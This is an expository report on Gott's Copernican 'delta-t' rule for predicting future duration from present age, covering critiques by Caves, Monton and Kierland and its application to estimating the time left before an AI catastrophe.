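# Copernican arguments and the time left before an AI catastrophe

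## What Gott claimed, and what it would mean for AI

Gott's rule uses only a thing's age to estimate how much longer it will last. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, thought of it in 1969 and published it in the journal *Nature* in 1993. He has since applied it to Broadway musicals, governments and the human species. The method requires no knowledge of what brings a thing to an end, so one can try it even on dangers that nobody has a good theory of, such as a catastrophe caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

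Gott had the idea at the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, while on holiday in Europe after graduating from Harvard. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997), published in *New Scientist*, describes his reasoning. He knew nothing special about East–West relations, but his visit had no connection with the Wall's beginning or end, so he was seeing it at a random moment of its existence. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was there during the middle two quarters of its lifetime. At the start of that period, the Wall's remaining life would be three times its age, and at the end it would be a third of its age. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989.

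Gott's prediction came fairly close to failing. The Wall stood for 28 years, so its second quarter began when it was seven, and Gott arrived when it was eight. Had he come two years earlier, the same reasoning would have given an upper limit of 18 more years, and the Wall would have lasted four years longer than that. Such a miss would not have been surprising, because the interval is meant to be right only half the time.

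Gott (1993) generalized the reasoning: a process of age $t_p$ lasts at least $Y$ times $t_p$ longer with probability $1/(1+Y)$. For the Wall, the chance of lasting at least 24 more years ($Y = 3$) was 1/4 and the chance of lasting at least 2⅔ more ($Y = 1/3$) was 3/4, so the chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years was 50%. Gott derives the rule, in what he calls the delta-t argument, by assuming that the process is observed at a random moment in its lifetime.

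In print, Gott preferred the 95% confidence level that scientists commonly use, which widens the limits on a thing's remaining lifetime to 1/39 and 39 times its present age. He put the age of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years, so he concluded with 95% confidence that the species will last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million.

Gott was struck by how ordinary this looks. Added to the 200,000 years already past, it gives the species a total of between 205,000 and 8 million years. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, the Neanderthals about 300,000, and the average mammal species lasts about 2 million. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), Gott also used the record of mammal extinctions to predict how much longer a randomly chosen mammal species would last, and got between 50,000 and 7.4 million years. The upper limits nearly agree, but the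 lower limits, which are what matter to anyone worried about the near future, differ by a factor of ten.

### Words for ages and chances

This report takes its terms from *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, by the physicist Caves (2000), a critic of Gott. The time a thing has lasted is its *present age* ($t_p$), the time it has left is its *future duration* ($t_f$), and the sum of the two is its *total duration* ($T$). For the Wall in 1969 these were 8, 20 and 28 years, though Gott could know only the 8. A *survival interval* is a range of future durations with a stated confidence, such as "2⅔ to 24 more years, at 50%".

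Caves also calls the underlying assumption the *temporal Copernican principle*. It holds that we do not observe a process at a special time in its life. The name comes from Copernicus, who removed the Earth from the centre of the universe. Cosmologists have since had great success by assuming that our place in space is unremarkable, and Gott extends the assumption to our place in time. He admits exceptions. For example, wedding guests should not use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because they were invited to see it begin.

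The remaining terms come from ordinary probability theory, and one of Caves's examples can illustrate them all. Someone looking for a book-club meeting walks into the wrong house during a birthday party and learns that the woman who lives there is turning 50. The problem is to predict how long she will live.

Suppose the visitor knows, before learning the woman's age, that of every 100 women in the country, 5 die before 50, 35 die between 50 and 80, and 60 live past 80 (the figures are invented). These proportions are the visitor's *prior*, the probabilities given to each possibility before the new evidence comes in. The evidence is that the woman has reached 50. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence under each possibility. It is zero if she was going to die before 50, and one if she was going to die later. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, then rescaling so that the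 results add up to 100%, gives the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence. The 5 early deaths drop out, leaving 95 women. The chance that she dies between 50 and 80 is therefore 35 in 95, or 37%, and the chance that she lives past 80 is 63%.

The *survival probability* is the chance of lasting at least a given time. A 50-year-old woman who had a 60% chance at birth of reaching 80 now has a 63% chance. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the end comes now, given that it has not come yet. It might be 3 in 1,000 per year for a woman of 50 and about 130 in 1,000 for a woman of 90. Hazard rates over a period determine the probability of surviving it. If the hazard stays at 3 in 1,000 for two years, the chance of surviving both is 0.997 times 0.997, or about 99.4%.

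Nearly all the information here came from the table of deaths. Learning the woman's age only ruled out one row. Gott does not dispute this, and in *New Scientist* he advised readers to estimate their own lifetimes from statistics on people who have died, which insurers call *actuarial data*. He wrote that his rule is most useful where no such data exist, and his main example was humanity, since "we know only one human race."

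### What would count as the end

There are no actuarial data on AI catastrophes either. From here on, *AI catastrophe* means human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's prospects, caused by advanced AI. This is close to what people in the field mean by "doom", which according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) generally covers extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the collapse of civilisation. A future in which people survive but permanently lose all control over their affairs would count. Because the loss must be permanent, a disaster that kills millions would not count if humanity recovered.

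Three questions about dates are easy to confuse. The first is when humanity will end, from any cause, and Gott's interval of 5,100 to 7.8 million years is an answer to it. The second is when someone will build an AI that could cause a catastrophe. That is a question about technical progress, and such a system could arrive and do no lasting harm. The third, which matters most here, is when AI will actually cause a catastrophe. The Berlin Wall was bound to come down some day, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, so this question may have no date as its answer.

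An answer to one of these questions only partly constrains the others. A guarantee that humanity will survive another 5,100 years would rule out extinction by AI for that long, but not permanent disempowerment, after which humanity could survive for a very long time. The upper limit of 7.8 million years does not carry over to AI at all, because something else, such as an asteroid, could end humanity within that time. A short essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, argues from our being typical observers that humanity will probably be gone within a million years. It adds that this argument doesn't show whether AI will be responsible, since there is "no shortage of doomsday scenarios".

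### Why the argument is tempting

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe as daunting, with no precedents or even close analogies to draw on. The expert guesses it collects range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). As of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 of those 5 percentage points.

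Estimates from inside the AI companies can be much higher and cover much shorter periods. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems behave as intended, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% but names no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These are all personal judgements rather than counts of past cases, and they rest on different assumptions.

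Gott's formula is appealing because it needs only an age, so two people who disagree about everything else in AI can agree on how old a thing is and get the same answer. If the species is 200,000 years old, Gott's rule, taken at face value, gives a chance of about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005%, that humanity ends within the next ten years from any cause. Hubinger's figure for the same ten years is at least 2,000 times as large. By 2100 the rule gives a chance of roughly 0.04%, compared with 5% on Metaculus.

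Gott would not have to call Hubinger mistaken for that reason. In the 2007 paper he grants that an estimate based on more data may well be more accurate than his. He compares his interval to the wide error box of an early X-ray telescope, inside which a better instrument may later find the source. But by data he means records of comparable cases, such as the terms served by earlier American presidents. He regards opinions about how long humanity will last as speculation, because there is no record of other intelligent species to base them on. Whether he would have to defer to an AI researcher's judgement therefore depends largely on whether it counts as data or speculation. It is not a count of cases, but it does draw on knowledge of a technology that did not exist for nearly all of the 200,000 years in the calculation. Using the age of the species in the calculation is also open to question,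 since the danger is so much younger.

Gott had something to say about intelligent machines as early as 1997, though as possible heirs of humanity and not as a threat to it. His list of ways the end might come named climate change, nuclear war, an asteroid or comet, and epidemics; AI was not on it. He imagined an optimist who points to space travel, genetic engineering and computers as signs that ours is a special age, one that might produce new intelligent species, "including intelligent machine species", and so improve the chances of survival. Such thinking, Gott warned, "may raise false hopes". If a discovery of this century secured a billion-year future for humanity and its descendants, nearly all the intelligent observers in that lineage would live after the discovery. To find oneself alive in the very century of the discovery would be an extraordinary coincidence. Why, he asked his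 readers, are you not an intelligent machine yourself? (This comes close to the birth-rank doomsday argument, which counts human births instead of years and which Bostrom, in *The Doomsday Argument*, treats separately from Gott's version.)

The essay on Edge applies the same reasoning to a machine takeover. If a civilisation of thinking machines replaced humanity and became far larger or longer-lived, we would be highly untypical among the intelligent beings of Earth, so the author thinks this outcome extremely unlikely. The reasoning therefore counts against one popular picture of an AI catastrophe as well as against optimism about humanity's future, at least if machines count as observers. It does not count against the possibility that AI destroys humanity and no large or long-lived civilisation follows.

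Gott took his argument as a warning and urged people to settle Mars while they still could. Others have found it reassuring. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, the writer Freddie deBoer used a version of it against those he calls "AI maximalists", who expect AI to overturn civilisation soon. As quoted in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a critical reply, he takes humanity to be 250,000 years old, assumes it will last 50,000 more, and compares a life of about 100 years with the total. That life covers one part in 3,000 of humanity's total span, so deBoer argues that expecting the upheaval to fall within it is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Both men start from the idea that the present is probably not special, but deBoer assumes how long humanity has left, whereas Gott's rule is supposed to estimate it.

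A lower bound on the time before an AI catastrophe would give a period in which the catastrophe is improbable, which would be good news for anyone who needs time to prepare. An upper bound would give a date by which the catastrophe has probably happened. The question is whether elapsed time alone can supply either bound, or both.

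## The delta-t argument, step by step

Gott gets his rule from two assumptions and a few lines of algebra. Set out in order, the argument runs:

1. We can observe the process only between its start and its end.
2. We are observing it at no special time.
3. Our observation is therefore equally likely to fall at any point in the process's lifetime. In other words, the fraction of the lifetime already past, $t_p/T$, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.
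4. That fraction therefore has a 95% chance of lying between 0.025 and 0.975.
5. The future duration $t_f$ therefore has a 95% chance of lying between $t_p/39$ and $39\,t_p$.

In the first step, Gott defines the "end" as the moment when the thing goes out of existence or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever happens first. Stonehenge could therefore end within his upper limit either because the stones fall down or because humanity dies out and leaves them standing.

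The second step is the temporal Copernican principle. Gott supported it in *Nature* by arguing that an intelligent observer is probably in an ordinary place, because there are by definition few special places and many ordinary ones.

The last step only rearranges the one before it. If 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, the other 39/40 is still to come, which is 39 times the present age. If 39/40 has passed, what remains is 1/39 of the present age. Other confidence levels work the same way. At a confidence of $f$ (0.95 in this case), the future duration lies between $t_p/k$ and $k\,t_p$, where

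$$k = \frac{1+f}{1-f} .$$

This makes $k$ equal to 39 at 95%, 19 at 90%, and 3 at 50%, the level Gott used for the Wall.

### From an age to a probability

The general rule needs only one limit. If a process lasts at least $Y$ times its present age longer, its total duration is at least $(1+Y)\,t_p$, so the fraction already past is at most $1/(1+Y)$. Since the fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this is $1/(1+Y)$ as well:

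$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) \;=\; P\!\left(\frac{t_p}{T} \le \frac{1}{1+Y}\right) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

Anyone worried about the near future will want the chance that the process ends within some number of years, $x$. Setting $Y = x/t_p$ and subtracting from one gives

$$P(\text{end within } x \text{ years}) \;=\; 1-\frac{1}{1+x/t_p} \;=\; \frac{x}{x+t_p}.$$

For the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old in 1969, this comes to 1/9, or 11%, for the first year, 38% for the first five years, and 71% for the 20 years the Wall had left.

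When $x$ is small compared with the present age, the formula is close to $x/t_p$. Gott's rule therefore gives a hazard rate of one divided by the age, which is 1 in 8 per year for a wall that is 8 years old and 1 in 28 per year for one that is 28. The hazard rate falls as a thing ages, but the chance of lasting at least as long again is always one half. Just before the Wall fell, the rule would have given it an even chance of standing for another 28 years.

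In 2006 the philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, checked that forecasts made this way stay consistent over time. Take a process that is 10 minutes old. The rule gives it a 1/2 chance of reaching 20 minutes and a 1/4 chance of reaching 40. Suppose it reaches 20. Updating the original forecast to rule out an earlier end gives it a chance of 1/4 divided by 1/2, or 1/2, of reaching 40. Applying the rule afresh at 20 minutes also gives 1/2.

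The rule has one odd consequence. Although the median future duration equals the present age, the average future duration is infinite. The average of a waiting time is the survival probability added up over all future times, and here that sum never settles:

$$E[t_f] \;=\; \int_0^{\infty} \frac{t_p}{t_p+x}\,dx \;=\; t_p\,\Big[\ln (t_p+x)\Big]_0^{\infty} \;=\; \infty .$$

The average remaining life that the rule gives the Wall depends on how far ahead we count. If we count only the next 1,000 years, the average in 1969 is 39 years. Counting the next million years raises it to 94, and counting the next billion raises it to 149. Everything added beyond the first few centuries comes from the small chance, under the rule, that the Wall outlasts every state in Europe. Medians and intervals are unaffected, but the rule gives no usable number to anyone who wants to multiply expected years by some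 cost or benefit.

### What the 95% is a percentage of

Gott's 95% intervals are certainly right about 95% of the time when processes are observed at random moments. If we observe a thousand processes, some lasting minutes and some lasting millennia, each at a random moment of its life, about 950 of those moments will fall in the middle 95% of the process's lifetime. In those cases, the interval from $t_p/39$ to $39\,t_p$ will contain the true future duration. Statisticians call this success rate the *coverage* of the method. It is the same however the lifetimes are distributed, so we can use the method without knowing their distribution.

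Coverage depends on the moments being random. Caves gives the example of meeting someone born in Britain whose age you have no clue about. Because life expectancy rose over the twentieth century, you should expect somewhat more of that person's life to lie ahead than behind. With that proviso, he fully accepts the claim about coverage but thinks it is trivial. In his 2008 restatement, a fan at a baseball game announces that half the people there are in the first half of their lives, and everyone yawns. But parents would probably call security if the fan then told them that, according to Gott, their one-month-old baby had a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game.

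Both announcements use the same arithmetic, but only the second involves someone's age. Gott calculated from life tables and the ages of the world's population that his 95% interval would be right for 96% of the people alive on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. He added that the success rate is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and the very old. The 96% is an average over all ages, so it is the right figure for a person of unknown age. The baby's parents know her age, so they should use the success rate for babies.

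### The timer, hidden and seen

Caves distinguishes the two situations with an example. Terrorists lock a prisoner in a room and tell him that at some time in the next 24 hours they will start a 30-minute timer, and that poison gas will fill the room when it runs out. Then they drug him, and he wakes to hear the timer ticking.

Suppose first that he cannot see the display. He has no reason to favor any point in the 30 minutes over another, so he should think himself equally likely to be at each. Every step of the delta-t argument holds for him. He has an even chance of having more time ahead than behind, and a 95% chance that the time ahead is between 1/39 and 39 times the time behind. But he can't turn these ratios into minutes, because he doesn't know how long the timer has been ticking.

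Now suppose he can see the display, and it reads 20 minutes. Gott's interval for the time left runs from 31 seconds to 13 hours, and the rule gives a two-thirds chance that more than ten minutes remain, even though he knows that exactly ten do.

Gott's interval contained the right answer, as it would at most readings. If the display read 15 seconds, though, the interval would put the remaining time at under ten minutes when nearly 30 remained. For this timer, the interval is always right at readings between 45 seconds and 29 minutes 15 seconds, and always wrong at any other. The 95% figure is correct while the display is hidden, because the good readings make up 95% of the half hour. Once the prisoner can read the display, the correct figure is either 100% or zero, depending on the reading.

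This prisoner knows the total duration, but in the cases that interest Gott nobody does. Caves's analysis also covers those cases, as a small change to the story shows. In the changed story, the captors toss a coin to choose between a 30-minute timer and a 60-minute one. There are 14,400 prisoners in this position, half with each timer. They all wake at noon, and their timers' starting times are spread evenly over the 24 hours of the day.

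A 30-minute timer is ticking at noon only if the captors started it in the previous half hour, which is true for 150 of the 7,200 prisoners who have one. A 60-minute timer is ticking if they started it in the previous hour, which is true for 300 of the other 7,200. The remaining timers have not started or have already run out. Among the 450 prisoners who wake to a ticking timer, the 60-minute timer is twice as common as the 30-minute one, even though the coin was fair. In general, we are more likely to come upon long processes than short ones, in proportion to their length.

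Next, suppose the prisoners look at the display. The 150 short timers are spread evenly over 30 minutes and the 300 long timers over 60, so there are five of each for every minute up to 30. Of the prisoners who read between 20 and 21 minutes, five have the short timer and five have the long one, which are the same even odds as the coin toss. A long timer was twice as likely to be running at noon, but a running long timer was half as likely to show this particular minute, so the two effects cancel. The same is true of any other reading below 30 minutes, while a reading above 30 rules out the short timer.

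Gott's rule gives every prisoner who wakes to ticking an even chance of having at least as much time ahead as behind. Sorting the 450 by what they read shows where that figure comes from:

| Reading on the timer | Prisoners | Those with at least as much time ahead as behind |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 150 | 150 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 150 | 75 |
| Over 30 minutes | 150 | 0 |
| All readings | 450 | 225 |

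The rule is exactly right over all the readings together, but badly wrong for anyone in the top or bottom row. It is right in the middle row only because the captors used a fair coin. Gott has said his formula is meant for a random member of a group, not for its youngest or oldest members, who are "special by definition". But a prisoner who can read the timer knows which row he is in.

### Caves's general result

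Caves proves the same thing for any set of durations. Write $w(T)$ for the prior probability of each total duration. He takes the temporal Copernican principle to mean that the process is equally likely to have started at any time, whatever its duration. On that reading, an observation at no special time will most likely find that the process has not begun or is already over. Removing those possibilities multiplies the prior by $T$, because longer processes are likelier to be in progress. Learning the age then multiplies it by $1/T$, because a longer process spends a smaller share of its life at any particular age. Together:

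$$p(T \mid t_p) \;\propto\; T\,w(T)\times\frac{1}{T} \;=\; w(T) \qquad \text{for } T \ge t_p .$$

What is left is the prior, with every duration shorter than the present age struck out and the rest scaled up to add to 100%. With $Q(t)$ for the probability, according to the prior, of lasting at least a time $t$, the forecast for a process of known age becomes

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p \mid t_p) \;=\; \frac{Q\big((1+Y)\,t_p\big)}{Q(t_p)} .$$

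The party guest made this calculation for the woman turning 50, and found that 60 of 95 women, or about 63%, went on to reach 80. Gott's rule happens to give almost the same answer, 62.5%, but it also gives her a 1 in 2 chance of reaching 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of reaching 150.

The guest didn't need the Copernican principle. As Caves points out, one could have ruled out the impossible durations at the start, without reasoning about starting times. He takes it as a sign of error that Gott's formula gives the same result for every prior. Everything we know before an observation about how long a thing will last is in the prior, so a formula that ignores the prior uses none of that knowledge. Only one prior, which is scale-free, makes the ratio above equal $1/(1+Y)$ at every age.

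Caves accepts the first part of Gott's reasoning about the Berlin Wall. If Gott had not known when the Wall went up, he could have given himself a 50% chance of being in the middle half of its life. But Gott did know, and Caves argues that this put him at a special time, eight years after construction. Gott should therefore have based his forecast on his prior beliefs about how long such walls last, ruling out lifetimes under eight years.

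Before Caves, P. Buch objected in a 1994 letter to *Nature* that Gott had gone straight from an age to a duration without a prior. Buch showed how to include one by multiplying the prior by $1/T$, and Gott adopted that version, choosing a prior that led back to his original rule. According to Caves, this version leaves out the factor $T$. In the two-timer story, the omission would make a prisoner with a reading of 20 minutes think the short timer is twice as likely as the long one, although the two are equally common among prisoners with that reading.

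### Did Gott mean it for everything?

The New York Times reported on the dispute in February 2000 and noted that Gott did not accept many of Caves's conclusions. The fullest defence of Gott came from Monton and Kierland. Caves had accused Gott of offering a rule that applies whatever else one knows, and so of dismissing scientific inquiry. Monton and Kierland call this reading uncharitable, because it makes the argument obviously flawed. When Kierland passes a room where a colleague is teaching, for example, he knows roughly when the class will finish, and it would be silly of him to apply Gott's rule instead. They think Gott knows this. He recommended the rule mainly for cases without actuarial data, and he accepted that if you know the decay rate of a radioactive particle, knowing its age doesn't help you predict when it will decay.

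On this reading, Gott would tell the prisoner to use his knowledge of the 30-minute timer, so the timer is not a counterexample to Gott's argument.

Gott has been less careful in applying the rule than in stating it. At 46, he applied it to himself and predicted that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years, although insurers have excellent data on men of that age. Monton and Kierland themselves point out that he invited readers to forecast the future of their current relationship. For a couple married 20 years, the rule would give one chance in five of another 80 years together. In 2008, Caves listed some two dozen things to which Gott had applied the rule and remarked that his cautions "don't cramp his style much". Gott does not reject other evidence in principle, but he has often ignored evidence that was easy to get, and his readers could understandably think the rule was universal.

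The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks the rule fails even when restricted to cases of real ignorance. As Monton and Kierland report his view, the claim that we observe a process at a random point in its lifetime is itself empirical, and someone with no data should get some before predicting anything. They reply by imagining a visitor to a park full of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. A sign beside one geyser says it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a sign beside another says 10 years. The visitor would be amazed if the second stopped while he was watching, but would think little of it if the first did. So even without data, he must expect the older geyser to go on for longer.

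That seems right, but it doesn't show whether Gott or Caves is correct. A visitor who thinks that geysers might last anything from minutes to centuries will, on reading "10 years", rule out all the shorter durations and so expect a long future. Caves's formula gives this result without appealing to random moments. Monton and Kierland call this change in expectations a "Gott-like shift", and they claim only that it is reasonable in many circumstances. They also describe the opposite shift. After infancy, the older a person is, the fewer years we expect them to have left.

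A second geyser example shows where Monton and Kierland disagree with Caves. Suppose you know that either all geysers erupt for an hour or all of them erupt for years, but not which. If a tour bus takes you to see an eruption begin and leaves a few minutes later, you learn nothing about how long it will last, since you would have seen those minutes in either case. If the bus instead happens to pass a geyser that began erupting a few minutes ago, Monton and Kierland count that as evidence for the hour, because a random moment in an hour-long eruption is much more likely to fall in the first few minutes than a random moment in a years-long one. On Caves's analysis, you still learn nothing. If geysers are equally likely to start at any time, the chance that this one started a few minutes before you passed is the same whether it will last an hour or years. The two analyses differ because Monton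 and Kierland in effect assume that you were bound to find the geyser erupting, while Caves assumes that you might have found it quiet.

They have three replies to Caves's factor $T$. The first is that Gott's prior could describe only the processes now in progress, rather than all that ever exist. Such a prior already includes the preference for longer processes, so nothing remains to cancel the $1/T$. Gott gives a similar reply using the example of a numbered tram in one's home town. More people come from large towns than from small ones, so home towns tend to be large. He agrees that this cancels the $1/T$ if we have records of town sizes. If we have no idea of the sizes, he thinks a vague prior suits home towns as well as it suits any others.

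The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule follow from a choice to be vague about the things one comes across rather than about the things that exist. Monton and Kierland find that choice reasonable but admit that rationality does not require it.

Their other two replies depend on extra information. Someone might know that processes of this kind are not spread evenly through time. In the extreme case, all of them exist now, so an observer is no more likely to come across a long one than a short one. Or someone might know that a process is easier to come across at some stages than at others. The cancellation does fail in either case, but the rule was meant for people who have no such information.

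The factor $T$ also drops out if you could not have observed the process before it began or after it ended, a special case that Monton and Kierland take from Bostrom. They call it somewhat far-fetched, which is true for walls and geysers. It matters more for humanity than they suggest, because no human being can observe the human species before it exists or after it is gone. One of the main disputes about the birth-rank doomsday argument is whether we should still consider a longer-lived species more likely to include us.

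For an ordinary process of known age, the two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Monton and Kierland write that the prior determines whether the present age carries any information about the future, and in which direction. Caves had said much the same. Statisticians who work without priors still face the problem. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) observes that one can calculate an estimate from a single observation by assuming that lifetimes follow a distribution of a particular shape with one unknown parameter. The width of the resulting interval depends on the assumed shape, and one observation is too little to check that assumption.

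## What it means to have no identifiable time scale

If every forecast from a known age depends on a prior, some prior must lie behind Gott's rule. In Buch's version of the argument, which multiplies the prior by $1/T$ for the random moment of observation, that prior is also $1/T$, as Caves reports:

$$p(T \mid t_p) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{T}\times\frac{1}{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(T \mid t_p) \;=\; \frac{t_p}{T^2} \quad\text{for } T \ge t_p .$$

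The $t_p$ in the numerator makes the posterior integrate to one. The posterior probability above $(1+Y)\,t_p$ is $1/(1+Y)$, as the rule requires.

Statisticians call $1/T$ the *Jeffreys prior*, after Harold Jeffreys, who recommended it for positive quantities of unknown size. It spreads probability evenly over factors of ten, so a duration between 1 and 10 years is as probable as one between 10 and 100. *German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World* (telescoper.blog, 2014) gives the example that 1,000 is a more probable value than 1,000,000, but the range from 1,000 to 10,000 is about as likely as the range from 1,000,000 to 10,000,000.

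Buch thought this prior discredited the rule, because its probabilities do not add up to one. It gives equal weight to each of infinitely many factors of ten, so the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. Gott replied that an improper prior is acceptable as long as the posterior adds up to one, as $t_p/T^2$ does. Caves agrees with Gott on this, and so do Monton and Kierland, though they mention that some philosophers of statistics reject improper priors altogether.

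Caves himself objected to the missing factor $T$. With that factor restored, one gets $t_p/T^2$ only by starting from a prior that is already $1/T^2$.

The two priors can describe the same kind of process, with $1/T^2$ applying to all the processes that ever exist and the Jeffreys prior to the ones we come across in progress. Suppose 1,000 processes of some kind last between 1 and 10 years. Under the $1/T^2$ prior, 100 others last between 10 and 100 years, and 10 last between 100 and 1,000. Each group has a tenth as many members as the one before, but its members last ten times as long, so at any moment about equally many from each group are in progress, as the Jeffreys prior implies. Caves himself made this point in 2008. It also explains why Monton and Kierland can defend the Jeffreys prior by applying it only to processes now in progress.

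Under the Jeffreys prior, the distribution of total durations stays the same when we change the unit of time. A duration between 1 and 10 units has the same weight whether the units are days or centuries. The $1/T^2$ prior instead preserves the joint distribution of present age and future duration for a process in progress, so the probabilities don't change if we stretch the past and the future by the same factor.

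The $1/T^2$ prior is improper too, but only because it gives infinite weight to very short durations. Once we know a process's age, we can rule out any shorter duration, and the remaining weight is finite. If we used $1/T$ as the prior for all processes and updated it as Caves does, the total weight would still be infinite after we learned the age, so we could not make a forecast.

### What "no time scale" asks of us

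Caves would allow Gott's rule only when we know that a process is in progress and cannot identify any time scale for it, past or future. If a process has no time scale, learning its age doesn't put us at a special time, because no age is special for it. By contrast, a reading of 20 minutes on a timer is special, but only because we know the timer runs for 30 minutes.

The rule can still apply when a moment is special in other ways. In one of Monton and Kierland's stories, a park ranger leads a visitor to a geyser just in time for its purple phase, which happens exactly once in each eruption. If the visitor has no idea whether that phase tends to come early or late, he has learned only the geyser's age. Monton and Kierland think he may use the rule if he could have used it for any other geyser in the park. Wedding guests can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they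 know it has just begun.

Very few things have no time scale at all. Monton and Kierland point out that no eruption on Earth can outlast the Sun, so even a visitor who knows nothing about geysers has an upper limit. Such a limit matters only when the thing's age begins to approach it. If the $1/T^2$ prior is cut off at 1,000 years, a thing 10 years old still has a 49% chance of lasting another 10 years, a thing 100 years old has a 44% chance of lasting another 100, and a thing 500 years old has no chance of lasting another 500. A lower limit makes no difference to anything that has already passed it.

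### A hazard of one over the age

The $1/T^2$ prior is easier to judge by the hazard rate it implies, which is the familiar one over the age. Adding up that hazard from the present age onwards gives back Gott's rule:

$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) \;=\; \exp\!\left(-\int_{t_p}^{(1+Y)t_p}\frac{dT}{T}\right) \;=\; e^{-\ln(1+Y)} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

This is a definite claim about how risk changes over a lifetime, so we can check it against processes whose hazard we know.

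One of Caves's examples is an excited atom, which has absorbed energy and will lose it at a random moment. It takes 20 minutes on average to do so, and the hazard is 1 in 20 per minute however long the atom has been excited. Suppose the atom has been excited for 15 minutes. Gott's rule gives a 95% interval of 23 seconds to 9¾ hours for the time remaining. It also gives a 20% chance that the atom stays excited for another hour, when the true chance is $e^{-3}$, or 5%.

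Caves thinks the rule's deeper fault is that it uses the atom's age at all, and that the wrong numbers are only a symptom. Half of such atoms decay within the next 14 minutes, whether they have been excited for one minute or for three hours. Gott's rule would predict that half decay within the next minute in the first case and within the next three hours in the second. Buch had raised this problem in his letter. Gott conceded the point for decays with a known rate, but maintained that his method applies if the rate is unknown and the average wait follows the Jeffreys prior.

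Gott's rule wrongly implies that the hazard for the woman celebrating her 50th birthday falls as she ages. It gives her a 2% chance of dying in the coming year, about seven times the figure of 3 in 1,000 used earlier. If she reaches 90, it gives her a 1.1% chance of dying within a year, when the real figure is about 13%. The rule overstates her risk at 50 and greatly understates it at 90, and the combined effect is an even chance that she passes 100. A human lifespan is a time scale, and her real hazard rises as she approaches it.

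### A magazine with a time scale

The right hazard is less obvious for a human institution. Caves's example is *Nature*, which was 123 years old when Gott's paper appeared in it in 1993. Gott's rule gave it an even chance of another 123 years. Caves thinks that the survival of such an institution depends on the length of a generation or of a human life, because its managers and loyal readers change over those periods. He first tries a constant hazard of 1 in 60 per year, then allows for the possibility that a long record of success makes further success more likely. His formula covers both:

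$$\lambda(T) \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the hazard rate, $\tau$ is the time scale (60 years for *Nature*), and $\beta$ sets how much the time scale matters. At $\beta = 0$ it drops out and the hazard is Gott's $1/T$. At $\beta = 1$ the hazard is a constant $1/\tau$. In between, the hazard falls with age, but more slowly than Gott's. The chance of lasting at least $Y$ times the present age longer is

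$$P(t_f \ge Y t_p) \;=\; \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{t_p}{\tau}\right)^{\beta}\frac{(1+Y)^{\beta}-1}{\beta}\right].$$

For another 123 years, $Y$ is 1. At $\beta = 1$ the exponent is $-123/60$, which gives 13%. At $\beta = 1/2$ it is $-1.19$, which gives 31%. Longer periods separate the hazards much further:

| Further years of publication after 1993 | Gott's rule ($\beta = 0$) | $\beta = 1/2$ | Constant hazard ($\beta = 1$) |
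|---|---|---|---|
| At least 123 | 50% | 31% | 13% |
| At least 492 | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| At least 1,107 | 10% | 0.2% | 1 in 100 million |

Over a short period, the three hazards give similar probabilities. The chance that *Nature* would close within ten years of 1993 was 8% under Gott's rule, 11% at $\beta = 1/2$ and 15% with the constant hazard. Caves wants to show that there are time scales here and that a prior should include them. He doesn't think the particular values, or even this formula, are important.

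The short-run agreement is partly luck, because *Nature*'s age in 1993 was only about twice the assumed time scale. If it had been one year old, Gott's rule would have given it an even chance of closing within a year, while the constant hazard would have given it less than a 2% chance. Caves notes that new magazines face particular dangers early on, which a constant hazard leaves out. In this family of hazards, Gott's rule overstates the risk to anything younger than $\tau$ and understates it for anything older. The estimated risk for something as young as advanced AI therefore depends heavily on whether its development has a time scale.

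Humanity may itself be younger than its time scale. In an alternative calculation, Gott used the record of mammal extinctions to estimate that humanity has between 50,000 and 7.4 million more years. A constant hazard with $\tau$ at 2 million years, the average lifetime of a mammal species, gives the same limits. Its yearly risk is a tenth of what Gott's rule gives for a species 200,000 years old. Gott evidently did not think this settled the matter, since he told The New York Times that prior information about the duration of intelligent species is weak. Caves agrees that humanity may no longer be subject to what determines other species' survival. But he concludes that our survival then depends on what we do, which we cannot learn from any statistical rule.

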